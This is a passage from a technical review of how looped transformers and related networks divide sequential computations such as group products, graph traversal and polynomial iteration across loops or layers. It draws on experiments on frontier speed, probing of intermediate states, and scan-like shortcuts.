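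The accuracy figures for S5 show the frontier moving without relying on τ. On a list of 32 elements, networks trained with n loops for n elements got 13% of positions right after 4 loops, 26% after 8, 38% after 12, 51% after 16, 78% after 24 and 99% after 32. Solving one position per loop would give 12.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 50%, 75% and 100%, not counting lucky guesses.

Block size affected speed much less than the training budget did. With about log₂ n + 3 loops in training, S4 networks had a median speed of 2.00 with two layers of width 128 and 2.73 with four layers of width 512. Doubling the layers and quadrupling the width should have made a bigger difference if speed simply reflected how much a block can compute.

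Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training prefers the slowest procedure that fits the budget. To show such a preference, they would have to find faster solutions that are equally easy to train at the same budget, and they did not search for any.

*Inside the Loop* gives some support from another task, in which the network follows a shuffled cycle of 16 nodes. When the task required 8 hops, networks that loop a two-layer block 16 times made about one hop per loop in two out of three cases, finished by loop 12 and did nothing further. Networks that loop an eight-layer block 4 times made several hops in one loop. All of these networks have 32 layers in total, so the ones with fewer loops always had bigger blocks. The loop budget may explain the difference, but the results would fit equally well if each hop took a fixed three or four layers.

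Zhang and colleagues' S4 networks avoid this problem because the block stays the same while the budget changes. When loops were plentiful, the S4 networks did less per loop and used all of them, while the hop-following networks finished early.

Sharing weights across loops doesn't guarantee that a model computes the same number of steps in each loop, either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained two-layer blocks, looped eight or six times, to walk eight steps on a graph. The intermediate outputs showed that a single network can do different things in different loops.

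### Changing the state partway through

The answers could become readable in order even if the network computed them in some other way. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one loop, let the remaining loops run, and recorded which final answers changed.

When Zhang and colleagues changed the state of an earlier position, positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, and positions ahead of it came out wrong. The boundary between the two groups moved along the list at the speed they had measured from the outputs, so the unsolved positions do depend on the states of the solved ones. Changes never affected earlier positions in the 72 combinations of position and loop they tried across two networks. This result is less informative, because a transformer without position information can represent the order of a list only if each position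 attends to just itself and earlier ones, which already prevents later positions from affecting earlier ones.

After such a change, damage to a stored product was permanent in 95 to 99% of cases in the S4 and S5 networks, but one A5 network repaired all but 2% of the damage within a loop. Zhang and colleagues also copied the solved part of one input's state into the run for another input. The S4 network kept the copied products, while the A5 network replaced almost all of them with the correct ones for its own input. Each loop of the A5 network therefore rechecks old products as well as adding a new one, and the speed v includes only the new one.

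When the parts of the block were changed separately, nearly all of the damage to other positions came through the first layer's attention. The second layer's attention had less than about a tenth of the effect. A network that advances several positions per loop may therefore not need a separate attention layer for each position.

### Giving a trained network a new budget

If the budget sets the speed, then changing the budget of a trained network should change its speed as well. Zhang and colleagues took networks trained with n loops and continued training with the logarithmic budget:

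| Group | Change of budget | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | n loops to about log₂ n + 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S4 | n loops to about log₂ n + 3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S4 | about log₂ n + 3 to n loops | 2.4 | 1.2 |

All four networks in each row learned the task under the new budget, but the slowdown in the last row was incomplete. At a speed of 2.0, the A5 networks still could not finish 32 elements in the 8 loops they now had, and they got 61% of the positions right.

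Starting from a trained network helped a lot. Only 8 of 22 A5 networks trained from scratch with n loops learned to chain products, and the others never got past the second position. Learning to combine two elements and pass the result along seems to be the hard part of training. Once a network can do that, the number of positions it covers per loop is fairly easy to change.

Zhang and colleagues tried to force the network to go one step at a time by revealing one element per loop, as in their parity control. This failed on both A5 and S5, even when they also trained the network on the revealed positions after every loop. Networks that saw the whole list from the start could learn A5, and then moved one position per loop by themselves.

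### Where speed stops following the budget

On parity, the speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops training allowed. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention can combine several bits as easily as one, so slowing down would not make the computation simpler. A5 networks followed the budget law when it called for about 2 positions per loop or fewer, with speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 for budgets of 2n, n and n/2 loops, but they reached only about 2.5 when it called for 4. Zhang and colleagues think the large table of A5 products limits how many steps fit in a loop. They conclude that the speed follows n/T between a minimum and a maximum that depend on the task.

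Speeds varied more for Z60 than for S4. Under the logarithmic budget, eight Z60 networks had speeds from 1.82 to 5.17, while sixteen S4 networks of the same size ranged from 1.86 to 2.42. This fits with Z60 having an easy shortcut, since a position that can add up the whole list at once doesn't need a frontier.

*SanSi* (2026), which presents a looped decision model, also suggests that the number of steps per loop depends on the task. In one test, five people swap objects in pairs, which is a chained product in words. The model reliably followed 2 swaps after one loop and 9 after eight, where "reliably" means at least 75% accuracy at that length and every shorter one. On another task, liar chains, it reliably followed 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Judging from accuracy alone, the model does roughly one step per loop on the first task and three on the second.

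S5 failed for a different reason. Small networks on the usual training schedule never learned it, failing even on lists of two. They learned to multiply a single pair in about 500 training steps for S4, 2,500 for Z60 and 4,000 for A5, but had not learned to do so for S5 after 40,000. Networks twice as wide learned the S5 pairs in 6,500 steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave these wider networks a long first stage on pairs alone, all ten then learned chains. Since A5 is just as hard as S5 in complexity theory, the obstacle was the size of S5's multiplication table rather than the lack of a shallow solution.

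### More loops and longer lists

Extra loops at test time help up to a point, because the end of the list stays unsolved if the loops run out before the frontier reaches it. The next table gives the share of correct positions for lists of 32 elements. The S4 and Z60 networks were trained with about 8 loops at this length, and the S5 networks with 32.

| Network | 8 loops | 16 loops | 24 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
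|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, logarithmic budget | 69% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Z60, logarithmic budget | 75% | 74% | 45% | 12% | 5% |
| A5, moved from n loops to the logarithmic budget | 61% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 13% |
| S5, budget of n loops | 26% | 51% | 78% | 99% | not reported |

When run for twice its training budget, the S4 network solved nearly everything, but at six times the budget its accuracy had fallen by about a fifth. The other two networks with tight budgets collapsed. In these networks, the later loops spoil finished answers instead of performing further steps. Because the speed can be measured on short lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v loops, rounded up, where n is the number of elements and v is the speed. A network with a speed of 2 would therefore stop after 24 loops for 48 elements. When they tested this rule on a tightly budgeted S4 network at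 this length, its accuracy was close to the best that any number of loops could give.

Networks do worse on longer lists, and the fastest do worst. Zhang and colleagues tested S4 networks on lists of 64, twice the training length, with 2.5 times as many loops as their training budget. The frontier covered 98% of the list in networks trained with n loops, 19% with n/2 and none with n/4. It covered 55% with 2n loops, so going slower than one position per loop did not help. The proportional relation between speed and budget applies to lengths at which a network still works, and a fast frontier seems more fragile.

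Zhang and colleagues saw a similar limit on a public benchmark for running parity, which trains on 32-bit strings and tests on 512-bit strings. Of four networks trained with n loops, two failed at 64 bits. The other two were perfect at 64 bits, got 100% and 96% of the strings completely right at 128, and got none right at 256 or 512. Every network with the logarithmic budget failed beyond 32 bits. Looped convolutional networks from earlier work solve the 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to convolution using only nearby positions, while attention lets distant ones interfere.

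### Why the scan is missing

The logarithmic budget should have suited a parallel scan. It allowed about 5 loops for 4 elements, 6 for 8, 7 for 16 and 8 for 32, while a scan with one round per loop needs only 2, 3, 4 and 5. A frontier fits this budget badly, because it would have to cover less than one position per loop on the shortest lists and four on the longest. But the 24 S4 networks trained this way had frontiers, with speeds between 1.86 and 3.33, and failed on the last positions of long lists at their training budget. They reduced the number of loops by a constant factor, and none learned a procedure that doubled its reach with each loop.

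A frontier that advances four positions per loop would also have met the logarithmic budget at 32 elements, and the networks trained with n/4 loops show that the same block can learn to do this. No training budget in these experiments required a scan. For 1,024 elements, the logarithmic budget would allow 13 loops, so a frontier would need to advance about 79 positions in each. Zhang and colleagues did not train at such lengths, so it is unclear whether their networks would switch to a scan or fail.

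Merrill and Sabharwal trained on longer lists, and their results look more like a scan. They used A5 products and untied transformers of 6 to 24 layers, with lists that grew in stages from 2 elements up to 128 or 512. For each depth, they took the best network and found the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. The number of layers d needed for a list of n elements followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

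with a good fit (r² = 0.93). By this formula, 6 layers are enough for about 23 elements and 24 layers for about 313. If every layer advanced a frontier by the same number of positions, four times the depth would give four times the length, whereas here it gives about thirteen times. Their slope of 4.8 layers for each doubling is also close to the 4 layers per round in their own construction for untied transformers. Extra width helped far less. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 positions.

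These results don't identify the mechanism, because Merrill and Sabharwal measured accuracy but not the order in which positions were solved or what the layers held. Each depth is a separate network, and Zhang and colleagues found that separate networks can run at very different speeds. A frontier that moves about 4 positions per layer in the 6-layer network and 13 in the 24-layer one would produce the same accuracies. That seems less likely than a scan, given how slowly A5 frontiers moved in the looped networks, but the data don't exclude it. The weights were also untied, so the data provide little evidence about what a looped block would learn.

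Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026), in *Rotate the Loop*, trained looped networks on lists of 128. Their two-layer blocks were four times as wide as Zhang and colleagues' small ones, and the number of loops in training varied at random up to 32. They compared an existing design with their own, which changes how the state passes from one loop to the next so that later loops can still read early results. They scored only the last position, which requires the product of all 128 elements:

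| Group and design | 16 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, existing design | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| A5, new design | 81% | 89% | 93% |
| S5, existing design | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| S5, new design | 71% | 81% | 84% |

To get the last position right after 16 loops, a network has to cover 8 positions per loop on average, three times the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues measured on A5. Either the wider block allows a much faster frontier or these networks do something closer to a scan. A clean scan of 128 elements takes seven rounds, so at one round per loop it would finish by loop 7. But accuracy kept rising after loop 16, up to loop 48, so in at least some cases the last answer took more than twice that long to settle. Zemtsov and colleagues did not measure when each position settled, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

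The extra loops also did no harm here, even at 48 loops, more than any network had in training. That may be because the number of loops varied in training, so the networks had to keep a finished answer stable.

### Whether weight tying is the cause

Zhang and colleagues argue that weight tying itself steers training towards a frontier, while ordinary transformers learn scans on the same kind of task. To test the effect of tying, they built networks with 12 layers in total and between 1 and 12 sets of weights, from fully looped (1 set) to untied (12 sets). In one version, all the networks had the same width. In the other, networks with more sets were narrower, so that all had the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy over all positions for lists of 64, averaged over three networks.

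| Group and comparison | 1 set (looped) | 2 sets | 3 sets | 12 sets (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, same width | 21% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| S4, same number of parameters | 21% | 28% | 27% | 15% |
| A5, same width | 10% | 23% | 17% | 15% |
| A5, same number of parameters | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

The untied networks did worse than the looped ones only when both had the same number of parameters, which made the untied networks much narrower. At the same width, the untied networks did slightly better on both groups. Accuracy is low in all cases. For A5, 10% accuracy corresponds to solving about five of the 64 positions and guessing the rest, so the gap between 10% and 5% is only a few positions.

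More importantly, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy for the untied networks, but not τ or a frontier speed. The claim that untied transformers learn scans comes from earlier work on other networks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that tying weights can help learning when parameters are scarce, but it doesn't show that untying them changes a frontier into a scan.

The comparison may also depend on training settings. *Inside the Loop* found that an untied 32-layer network failed on the cycle task in all five runs at one learning rate but succeeded in four of five at a lower one. A looped network of the same depth succeeded at both rates. Zhang and colleagues used only one learning rate for each network size.

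They tested one other explanation, that the looped networks lacked the position information a scan needs to find the right partner. The frontier remained when they added learned positions. But the block receives only the state and the tokens, not the loop number, so a network running a scan would have to track the round in its own state. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction needs 8 layers for each round, and Zhang and colleagues' blocks had only 2 or 4. Saunshi and colleagues' one-layer construction shows that a small block can be enough in theory, so these limits don't rule out a scan, but they make the frontier easier to learn.

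## Experiments that look for the intermediate states

Zhang and colleagues scored their networks at every position, so the networks had to produce every intermediate product. A network scored only on its final answer during training can leave the intermediate values out. Liang and colleagues trained looped networks this way on tasks whose correct intermediate values can be calculated, then searched the networks' internal states for those values. Some networks held the values in order, advancing one algorithm step per loop in one design and about one and a half in another. Others gave the right answers, but the earlier values were faint or missing.

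### Two designs trained on final answers

Every input is a starting value followed by a list of operations, and the answer is the value after the last operation. In polynomial iteration, each operation is a multiplier x, which turns the value s into s·x + 1 modulo a fixed number. In finite-state composition, each operation is one of 8 or 16 fixed functions on a set of 16 or 32 states. In knowledge-graph traversal, the value is one of 100 entities and each operation is a relation that leads from one entity to another. Training inputs had at most 11 operations, or 12 tokens including the starting value. All the main networks looped a block of three layers and received no information about positions.

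One design, here called length-matched, runs as many loops as the input has tokens, in both training and testing. The other, sampled-loop, draws the number of loops at random between 2 and 8 in training, regardless of input length, and the user chooses the number at test time. The designs also differ in how the input enters the model, in normalization and in where the answer appears, so Liang and colleagues don't attribute differences in their results to the loop schedule alone.

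Liang and colleagues look for intermediate values by running the network's output layer after every loop, as Zhang and colleagues did. This method, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every possible value. If the correct value gets a high probability, the state contains it in the same form as an answer, but the network may not use it.

They therefore also swap states by copying the vector at one position from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient). If the recipient then produces the result of applying its own operations to the donor's value, the copied vector must have carried that value.

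### One running value, one operation per loop

The length-matched network keeps its running value at a marker at the end of the input, where the answer will appear. On knowledge-graph inputs of 15 tokens, longer than any in training, the logit lens showed the correct next entity at the marker after every loop checked. It showed almost nothing at the positions of the operations. Attention from the marker moved along the list by one operation per loop.

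The swaps confirmed this. When Liang and colleagues replaced the vector at the marker with a donor's, the network applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth operation, 94% at the eleventh and 95% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range.

The network has no loop counter, so it needs another way to track its place in the list of operations. Liang and colleagues found that each operation's vector changes after the network has used it. When they replaced an operation's vector, at its turn, with the one it normally has two loops later, the network skipped the operation, and the share of correct entities fell from 100% to 9%. Adding one fixed direction to the vector, the same for every operation, brought the share back to 100%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Attention between neighbouring operations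 moves the cue for the network's place forward. Blocking this attention past the eleventh operation lowered the accuracy of later intermediate values from 84% to 0.6%.

This is as clear a case of one step per loop as any found in trained networks, and Liang and colleagues found the same pattern on polynomial iteration with modulus 11 and on finite-state composition. The networks may work this way because they were trained with one loop per token. Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained with the same budget, also moved one position per loop. Liang and colleagues did not train the length-matched design with fewer loops, so it is unclear whether it would then apply several operations per loop.

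Even here, the loop count reliably indicates the number of steps performed only while the network works. Final accuracy was 100% at 12 tokens, 70% at 20 and 2% at 30. In a separate sample of 64 inputs with 30 tokens, every run made a mistake, the first within about eight loops on average, and none recovered permanently. The remaining loops still ran but no longer performed the intended steps. The running value seems to degrade. When Liang and colleagues replaced it in a 30-token run with the value from the same list cut to 20 tokens, the accuracy of the next step rose from 5.5% to 84%.

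### A front that moves faster than one position per loop

The sampled-loop network has no central running value. Each intermediate entity appears at the position of the operation that produces it, and the front of solved positions advances along the list, as in Zhang and colleagues' networks. Liang and colleagues describe its speed as roughly one to two positions per loop. They also recorded, on lists of 29 operations, the furthest position at which the correct entity had an average probability of at least 0.5:

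| Loops completed | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front position | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The front advances about 1.5 positions per loop up to the eleventh operation, the longest distance in training, and one position per loop after that. Part of this slowdown may come from the measure, since the network's probabilities fall with depth and later positions take longer to reach the threshold. At one position per loop, the front could not have finished the longest training lists, which had 11 operations, because training never ran more than eight loops.

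In the swap experiments, Liang and colleagues paired inputs that had the same relations but different starting entities, then copied a vector from one input (the donor) into the other. Copying it at the fifth operation made the final answer match the donor's in 73% of cases, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 86%. Copying it at the twelfth operation made the next entity match the donor's in 56% of cases.

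These experiments also show that it matters when an intermediate state is read. An entity is useful for the next step soon after the network computes it. Five loops later, the logit lens still decoded one such entity correctly in 97% of cases, but when Liang and colleagues copied this older vector to the front, the probability of the correct next entity was 0.04, compared with 0.65 for the fresh vector. A value that can still be decoded may therefore no longer play any part in the computation.

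Looking only at a network's last state can lead to the opposite error, missing intermediate values that the network did compute. In two more sampled-loop networks, the entities after 12 and 13 operations reached a probability of about 0.9 at some point in the run. After 15 loops, the average probability of the first 13 entities was 0.91 in one network and 0.07 in the other, which had the higher final accuracy (95% against 83%).

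### Hops and loops when training does not match them

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) introduced the sampled-loop design in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, arguing that a real system rarely knows in advance how many steps a question needs. They looped a four-layer block on a graph with 200 entities and 10 relations. Training started with short chains and added a hop whenever the network reached 95% accuracy on the current length. The network learned chains of up to 13 hops with six loops in training and up to 16 with seven or eight, which is two or slightly more hops per loop. When they drew the number of loops at random, again between 2 and 8, the network learned at least 19 hops.

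The network with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four hops, and then quickly learned chains of up to 19. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with products, where the hard part was learning to combine two elements.

Kohli and colleagues then ran the networks for more loops than in training. The network trained with six loops reached 17 hops and the one trained with eight reached 24, so the additional loops did perform additional steps. This worked only for networks trained with more than four loops. The network's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one rose with each loop to a peak and then declined, and with random loop counts, going beyond 15 loops brought no further gain on longer chains. A rule that stopped the run when the output had both settled and become confident used more loops on longer chains. Stopping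 as soon as the output settled often ended the run too early, because the output could stay nearly the same between loops while the network was still uncertain.

Accuracy on long chains doesn't show whether the network visited the entities in order. Kohli and colleagues decoded intermediate entities only on two-hop questions. In a network with two loops, the first loop found the intermediate entity and the second found the answer. That is one hop per loop, whereas a block of the same depth averaged two or more hops per loop on long chains.

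In Kohli and colleagues' first version of the long-chain task, the last few relations almost determined the final entity, so a network could ignore the rest of the chain. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well even at 80 hops, including one with only four training loops, which made it look as if a single layer was performing several hops. The researchers then took a 60-hop example and replaced the state at one position and layer at a time with the state from an unrelated example. Only replacements near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer. They rebuilt the graph so that every relation was a permutation, meaning that it never leads from two different entities to the same one, and the networks then reached only the depths given above.

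### Tasks that forget

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) describe when such shortcuts are possible, and Liang and colleagues apply this account to looped networks. The task is compressible at a given point in the list if the remaining operations would turn the possible values of the running state into a smaller number of different answers. A network can then drop some distinctions between those values without affecting the answer.

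In polynomial iteration with modulus 50, the last few multipliers can determine the answer. Suppose the last three are 10, 15 and 3. A value of 7 goes to 21, then 16, then 49, and a value of 8 goes to 31, then 16, then 49. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 leaves only five possible values (1, 11, 21, 31 and 41), and multiplying any of these by 15 and adding 1 gives 16. Any list of multipliers that ends in 10, 15, 3 therefore has the answer 49, however long it is.

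A step with multiplier x turns two values u and v into u·x + 1 and v·x + 1, so it multiplies their difference by x. After all the remaining steps, the difference is (u − v)·P, where P is the product of the remaining multipliers. The two values give the same answer exactly when the modulus divides this difference. The number of answers still possible is therefore the modulus divided by its largest common factor with P. If the modulus is 50 and the remaining multipliers are 10 and 7, P is 70, the largest common factor is 10, and five answers are possible.

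A prime modulus such as 11 divides (u − v)·P only if it divides one of the factors, which never happens when u and v are different and every multiplier is between 1 and 10. All 11 values then lead to different answers, so a network has to keep all of them distinct. The same is true of any task in which every operation is a permutation.

Liang and Pan tested this on CODI, a continuous-thought model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats such models and looped transformers as two kinds of latent reasoning, which replaces written steps with computation on hidden states. CODI learns both to write out its steps and to answer after a fixed number of thought vectors, six by default. Training pulls its state just before the answer in the second mode towards its state in the first. The table below shows CODI's accuracy when it uses the thought vectors, on lists of up to 32 numbers,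 and that of another transformer of the same size that learned to write out its steps. The second column, calculated from the rule of the task, is the average number of final multipliers that are enough to determine the answer, as 10, 15 and 3 are, if every multiplier from 1 up to the modulus minus 1 is equally likely.

| Modulus | Final multipliers that settle the answer | CODI's accuracy with thought vectors | Other transformer's accuracy with written steps |
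|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 45 | 8 | 67% | 100% |
| 42 | 9 | 66% | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 44% | 100% |
| 44 | 15 | 34% | 97% |
| 49 | 16 | 20% | 100% |
| 46 | 45 | 17% | 94% |
| 41, 43, 47 (prime) | no number is enough | 8–9% | 100%, 29%, 91% |

Accuracy with thought vectors falls steadily as the task takes longer to forget earlier values, although Liang and Pan stress the contrast between prime and composite moduli. The modulus 46 is composite but almost as hard as a prime, because 23 is the only multiplier below 46 that can remove the last distinctions between those values. Accuracy with written steps depends much less on the modulus, apart from an unexplained failure at 43.

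The internal states fit this account. With modulus 50 and two or three operations, CODI's thoughts usually contained all the intermediate values. With four or more, only the last one or two values could be decoded, even on lists with 31 operations. Varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 made little difference. In the two-operation case, replacing the state just before the first thought with the state from another run changed the answer to that run's answer in 90% of cases, but doing the same at the fifth thought did so in fewer than 1%. Most of the useful computation happened early, so the six thoughts did not correspond to six steps.

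### Looped networks with faint intermediate values

Liang and colleagues trained both looped designs on several versions of each task and recorded which networks extended to inputs longer than those in training:

| Task | Does the task lose information? | Length-matched networks that extended | Sampled-loop networks that extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, composite modulus | yes | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
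| Polynomial, prime modulus | no | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Finite-state, half the functions permutations | yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Finite-state, all functions permutations | no | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Knowledge graph | no | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Compressibility makes a clear difference on the polynomial task but none on finite-state composition, where the sampled-loop networks succeeded with 8 functions and failed with 16, whether or not the functions lost information. So compressibility makes a shortcut available, but it doesn't determine whether a network learns the task.

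Whether a task loses information helps predict which intermediate values show up. When the task loses none, the successful length-matched networks held nearly complete sequences of intermediate values. With modulus 50, and in a harder finite-state setting where half the functions were permutations, the early values were faint and the correct ones became clear only near the last loops. This pattern was stronger in the sampled-loop networks. In one finite-state setting with 8 functions, many intermediate values stayed faint on inputs of 8, 15 and 20 tokens, but the final answer still reached a high probability.

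With modulus 48, on average the last six multipliers in a list of 30 determine the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network computed 30 steps. The reference procedure therefore overstates how much serial reasoning the task needs, and dividing its steps by the number of loops overestimates the steps per loop, as with the 80-hop chains.

### Discarding information or combining it in another order

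A parallel scan can also give the right answer without the intermediate values, but it discards nothing. On polynomial iteration, it would combine operations before applying them to a value. With modulus 11, the multipliers 3 and 7 turn s into (3s + 1)·7 + 1 = 21s + 8, which reduces to 10s + 8. The next two multipliers, 2 and 9, give the rule 7s + 10. Applying this rule to the result of the first gives 70s + 66, which reduces to 4s. Four operations take two rounds this way, and the values after the first and third operations never appear. All 11 starting values still give different answers.

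A lossy shortcut takes fewer steps because the early part of the list doesn't affect the result, so it works only on compressible tasks. A scan also works with prime moduli and permutations, because it uses the whole list and needs fewer rounds only by doing many operations in parallel.

The successful networks on tasks that lose no information are therefore the best evidence about order. The length-matched network for modulus 11 could have combined its operations with little computation, since each combined rule is just two numbers, but the logit lens found its running values in order, with 95 to 98% accuracy. On the knowledge graph, a scan would take a lot of computation, because the combined effect of several relations is a table with an entry for each of the 100 entities. The networks on this task also went through the list in order.

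The results at modulus 50 are harder to interpret because the task allows both a scan and a lossy shortcut, and either would leave early values faint. The sequential solution at modulus 11 makes a scan less likely, but Liang and colleagues did not identify the method the network uses at modulus 50. One test would be to use lists of multipliers that share no factor with 50, such as 3, 7, 9 and 11. These multipliers preserve information about earlier values, so a network that relies on the end of the list should fail, while one that combines all the operations should still succeed. Another test would be to look for the coarser value that a lossy shortcut needs, such as the remainder after division by 5.

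The logit lens also detects only what the output layer can read, and Liang and colleagues did not train a separate decoder for the looped networks. They point out that a network could encode a value differently or spread it over several positions. A faint reading at modulus 50 is therefore weaker evidence than a clear one at modulus 11, especially since they supported the clear one with interventions on the states.

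## The same question in other networks

Ordinary transformers also packed several algorithm steps into one layer in experiments from 2022, before most of the work on looped transformers. Graph networks that reuse one set of weights do it too. Comparisons that show whether looping changes how a network packs its steps are much harder to find.

### Combining moves instead of tracking positions

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, the machines that recognize regular languages. An automaton that reads T symbols one at a time makes T updates. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows with log T.

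Take a walker on a row of four squares who moves one square right (R) or left (L), and stays put if a wall is in the way. Written as state tables, the moves and some of their combinations look like this:

| Moves | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 | From square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| RR | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| LL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RRLL | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

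To find where the walker ends up after RRLL, the network combines the first two moves and the last two at the same time, then combines the two results. This takes two rounds instead of four updates. The network doesn't track the walker's position along the way. It uses the starting square only at the end, when it looks that square up in the last table. With 100 moves, seven rounds are enough. This method is a parallel scan, in which attention fetches the earlier table and the feed-forward layers compute the combination. For a machine with q states, the vectors need a length proportional to q, and the feed-forward layers need a width proportional to q².

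Without tables that combine so compactly, a layer could still make ten updates at once by storing the outcome of every possible run of ten symbols. But with 60 symbols, as in A5, there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ such runs.

Some tasks allow even shallower shortcuts. For the walker, Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any number of squares and moves, if the network can also take the maximum of several numbers. If the walker never hits a wall, its position is the starting square plus the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, which attention can add up in one step. Otherwise, the network has to find the last time the walker stood at either end of the row and count only the moves since then, because no wall has blocked any of them.

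Liu and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, with 100 symbols per input. On every machine, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy, though training was unstable. A 16-layer network that makes 100 updates averages more than six per layer. In the networks that learned the walker task, some attention heads added up moves evenly and others picked out the walls, as in the two-layer construction, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks implement that construction.

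The shortcuts became much less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. An older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time stayed perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write out its intermediate states and to favour recent tokens. Zhang and colleagues later found the same weakness in their fastest looped networks, so it doesn't depend on looping.

### A scan that shows up layer by layer

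Liu and colleagues mostly measured accuracy, which can't distinguish a scan from a fast frontier. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined the models' internals. They trained models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects to predict the arrangement after every shuffle. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

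Li and colleagues trained a small classifier at each layer to read the correct arrangement from the model's state. If the model applied one shuffle per layer, 6% of the positions would be readable after six layers. If it used a scan, 64% would be, because the solved stretch would double with each layer. The readable share grew roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers solved exponentially longer sequences. If the model had solved a fixed number of positions per layer, the share would have grown linearly. Merrill and Sabharwal's results on A5 do not include this measurement.

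Li and colleagues also changed the first shuffle of an input, which changes the answer, and then restored the original states of the first few positions at one layer. If this brings the original answer back, the model still needed those positions. In a scan, the model needs fewer positions with each layer, because after six layers, for example, the last position already holds the combined effect of the last 64 shuffles and has to fetch only the combined effect of the earlier ones. The models did ignore a longer stretch at the start of the input with each layer, and its length again grew exponentially.

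Some models first worked out whether the whole sequence of shuffles was odd or even, then used a scan to choose among the remaining arrangements. A shuffle is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and a sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd shuffles. A few layers can count these without a scan, and the result rules out half of the possible arrangements. The order of the training examples alone could decide whether a model learned this variant or the plain scan. Models trained first to predict whether a sequence was odd or even tended to learn the variant with the count, while those trained first to predict the next word in artificial documents tended to learn the plain scan. Models with the plain scan generally coped better with longer inputs, although both kinds failed on inputs not much longer than those in training.

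A fixed-depth network can track any number of shuffles of three objects by counting swaps and rotations. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model had learned this method, even though it needs fewer layers than a scan when inputs are long. So untied transformers don't always learn the shallowest solution either.

Li and colleagues point out that each procedure would produce these patterns, but that the patterns alone don't prove a model uses it. A bigger limitation for the comparison with looped networks is that a 12-layer model could never have applied 100 shuffles at one per layer, so the experiment shows what models learn when the slow procedure doesn't fit. Zhang and colleagues' networks with one loop per element had enough loops for the slow procedure, and most of those that learned the task used it.

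### Graph networks with one processor

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node of a graph. In each iteration, every node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its vector. Many of these networks apply the same update, called the processor, in every iteration, much as looped transformers reuse the same layers. Researchers often train them on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms that includes the correct intermediate states. The network learns to reproduce one of these states after every iteration, so the designer decides how many algorithm steps an iteration covers.

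Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, used such labels to compare sequential algorithms with parallel ones for the same task. Bubble sort, for example, compares one pair of neighbours at a time. Odd-even sort compares many pairs at once. It alternates between rounds that compare the first and second numbers, the third and fourth, and so on, and rounds that compare the second and third, the fourth and fifth, and so on. It sorts 4, 3, 2, 1 in four rounds, which give 3, 4, 1, 2, then 3, 1, 4, 2, then 1, 3, 2, 4, and then 1, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort makes six comparisons on the same list. With 64 numbers, odd-even sort takes at most 64 rounds and bubble sort up to 2,016 comparisons, so an iteration trained on odd-even sort does the work of about 32 bubble-sort steps.

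The networks trained on inputs of up to 16 items, and Engelmayer and colleagues tested them on inputs of 64 items. The ranges below cover four kinds of processor, with three runs each.

| Task | Sequential algorithm | Score | Parallel algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a sorted list | binary search | 3–80% | comparing all items at once | 100% |
| Sorting | bubble sort | 29–58% | odd-even sort | 34–78% |
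| Finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another | Kosaraju's algorithm | 26–35% | searching forwards and backwards at the same time | 41–82% |

Training on the parallel algorithm took less than half as long as training on a sequential one for searching and for grouping nodes, and less than a quarter as long for sorting. The sorting scores varied by up to about 26 points between runs, so the advantage in sorting is less certain. Engelmayer and colleagues argue that in a sequential algorithm most nodes only have to keep their information intact, which the network also has to learn to do. But because the labels fix the number of steps per iteration, their results can't show how many steps a network would take without that constraint.

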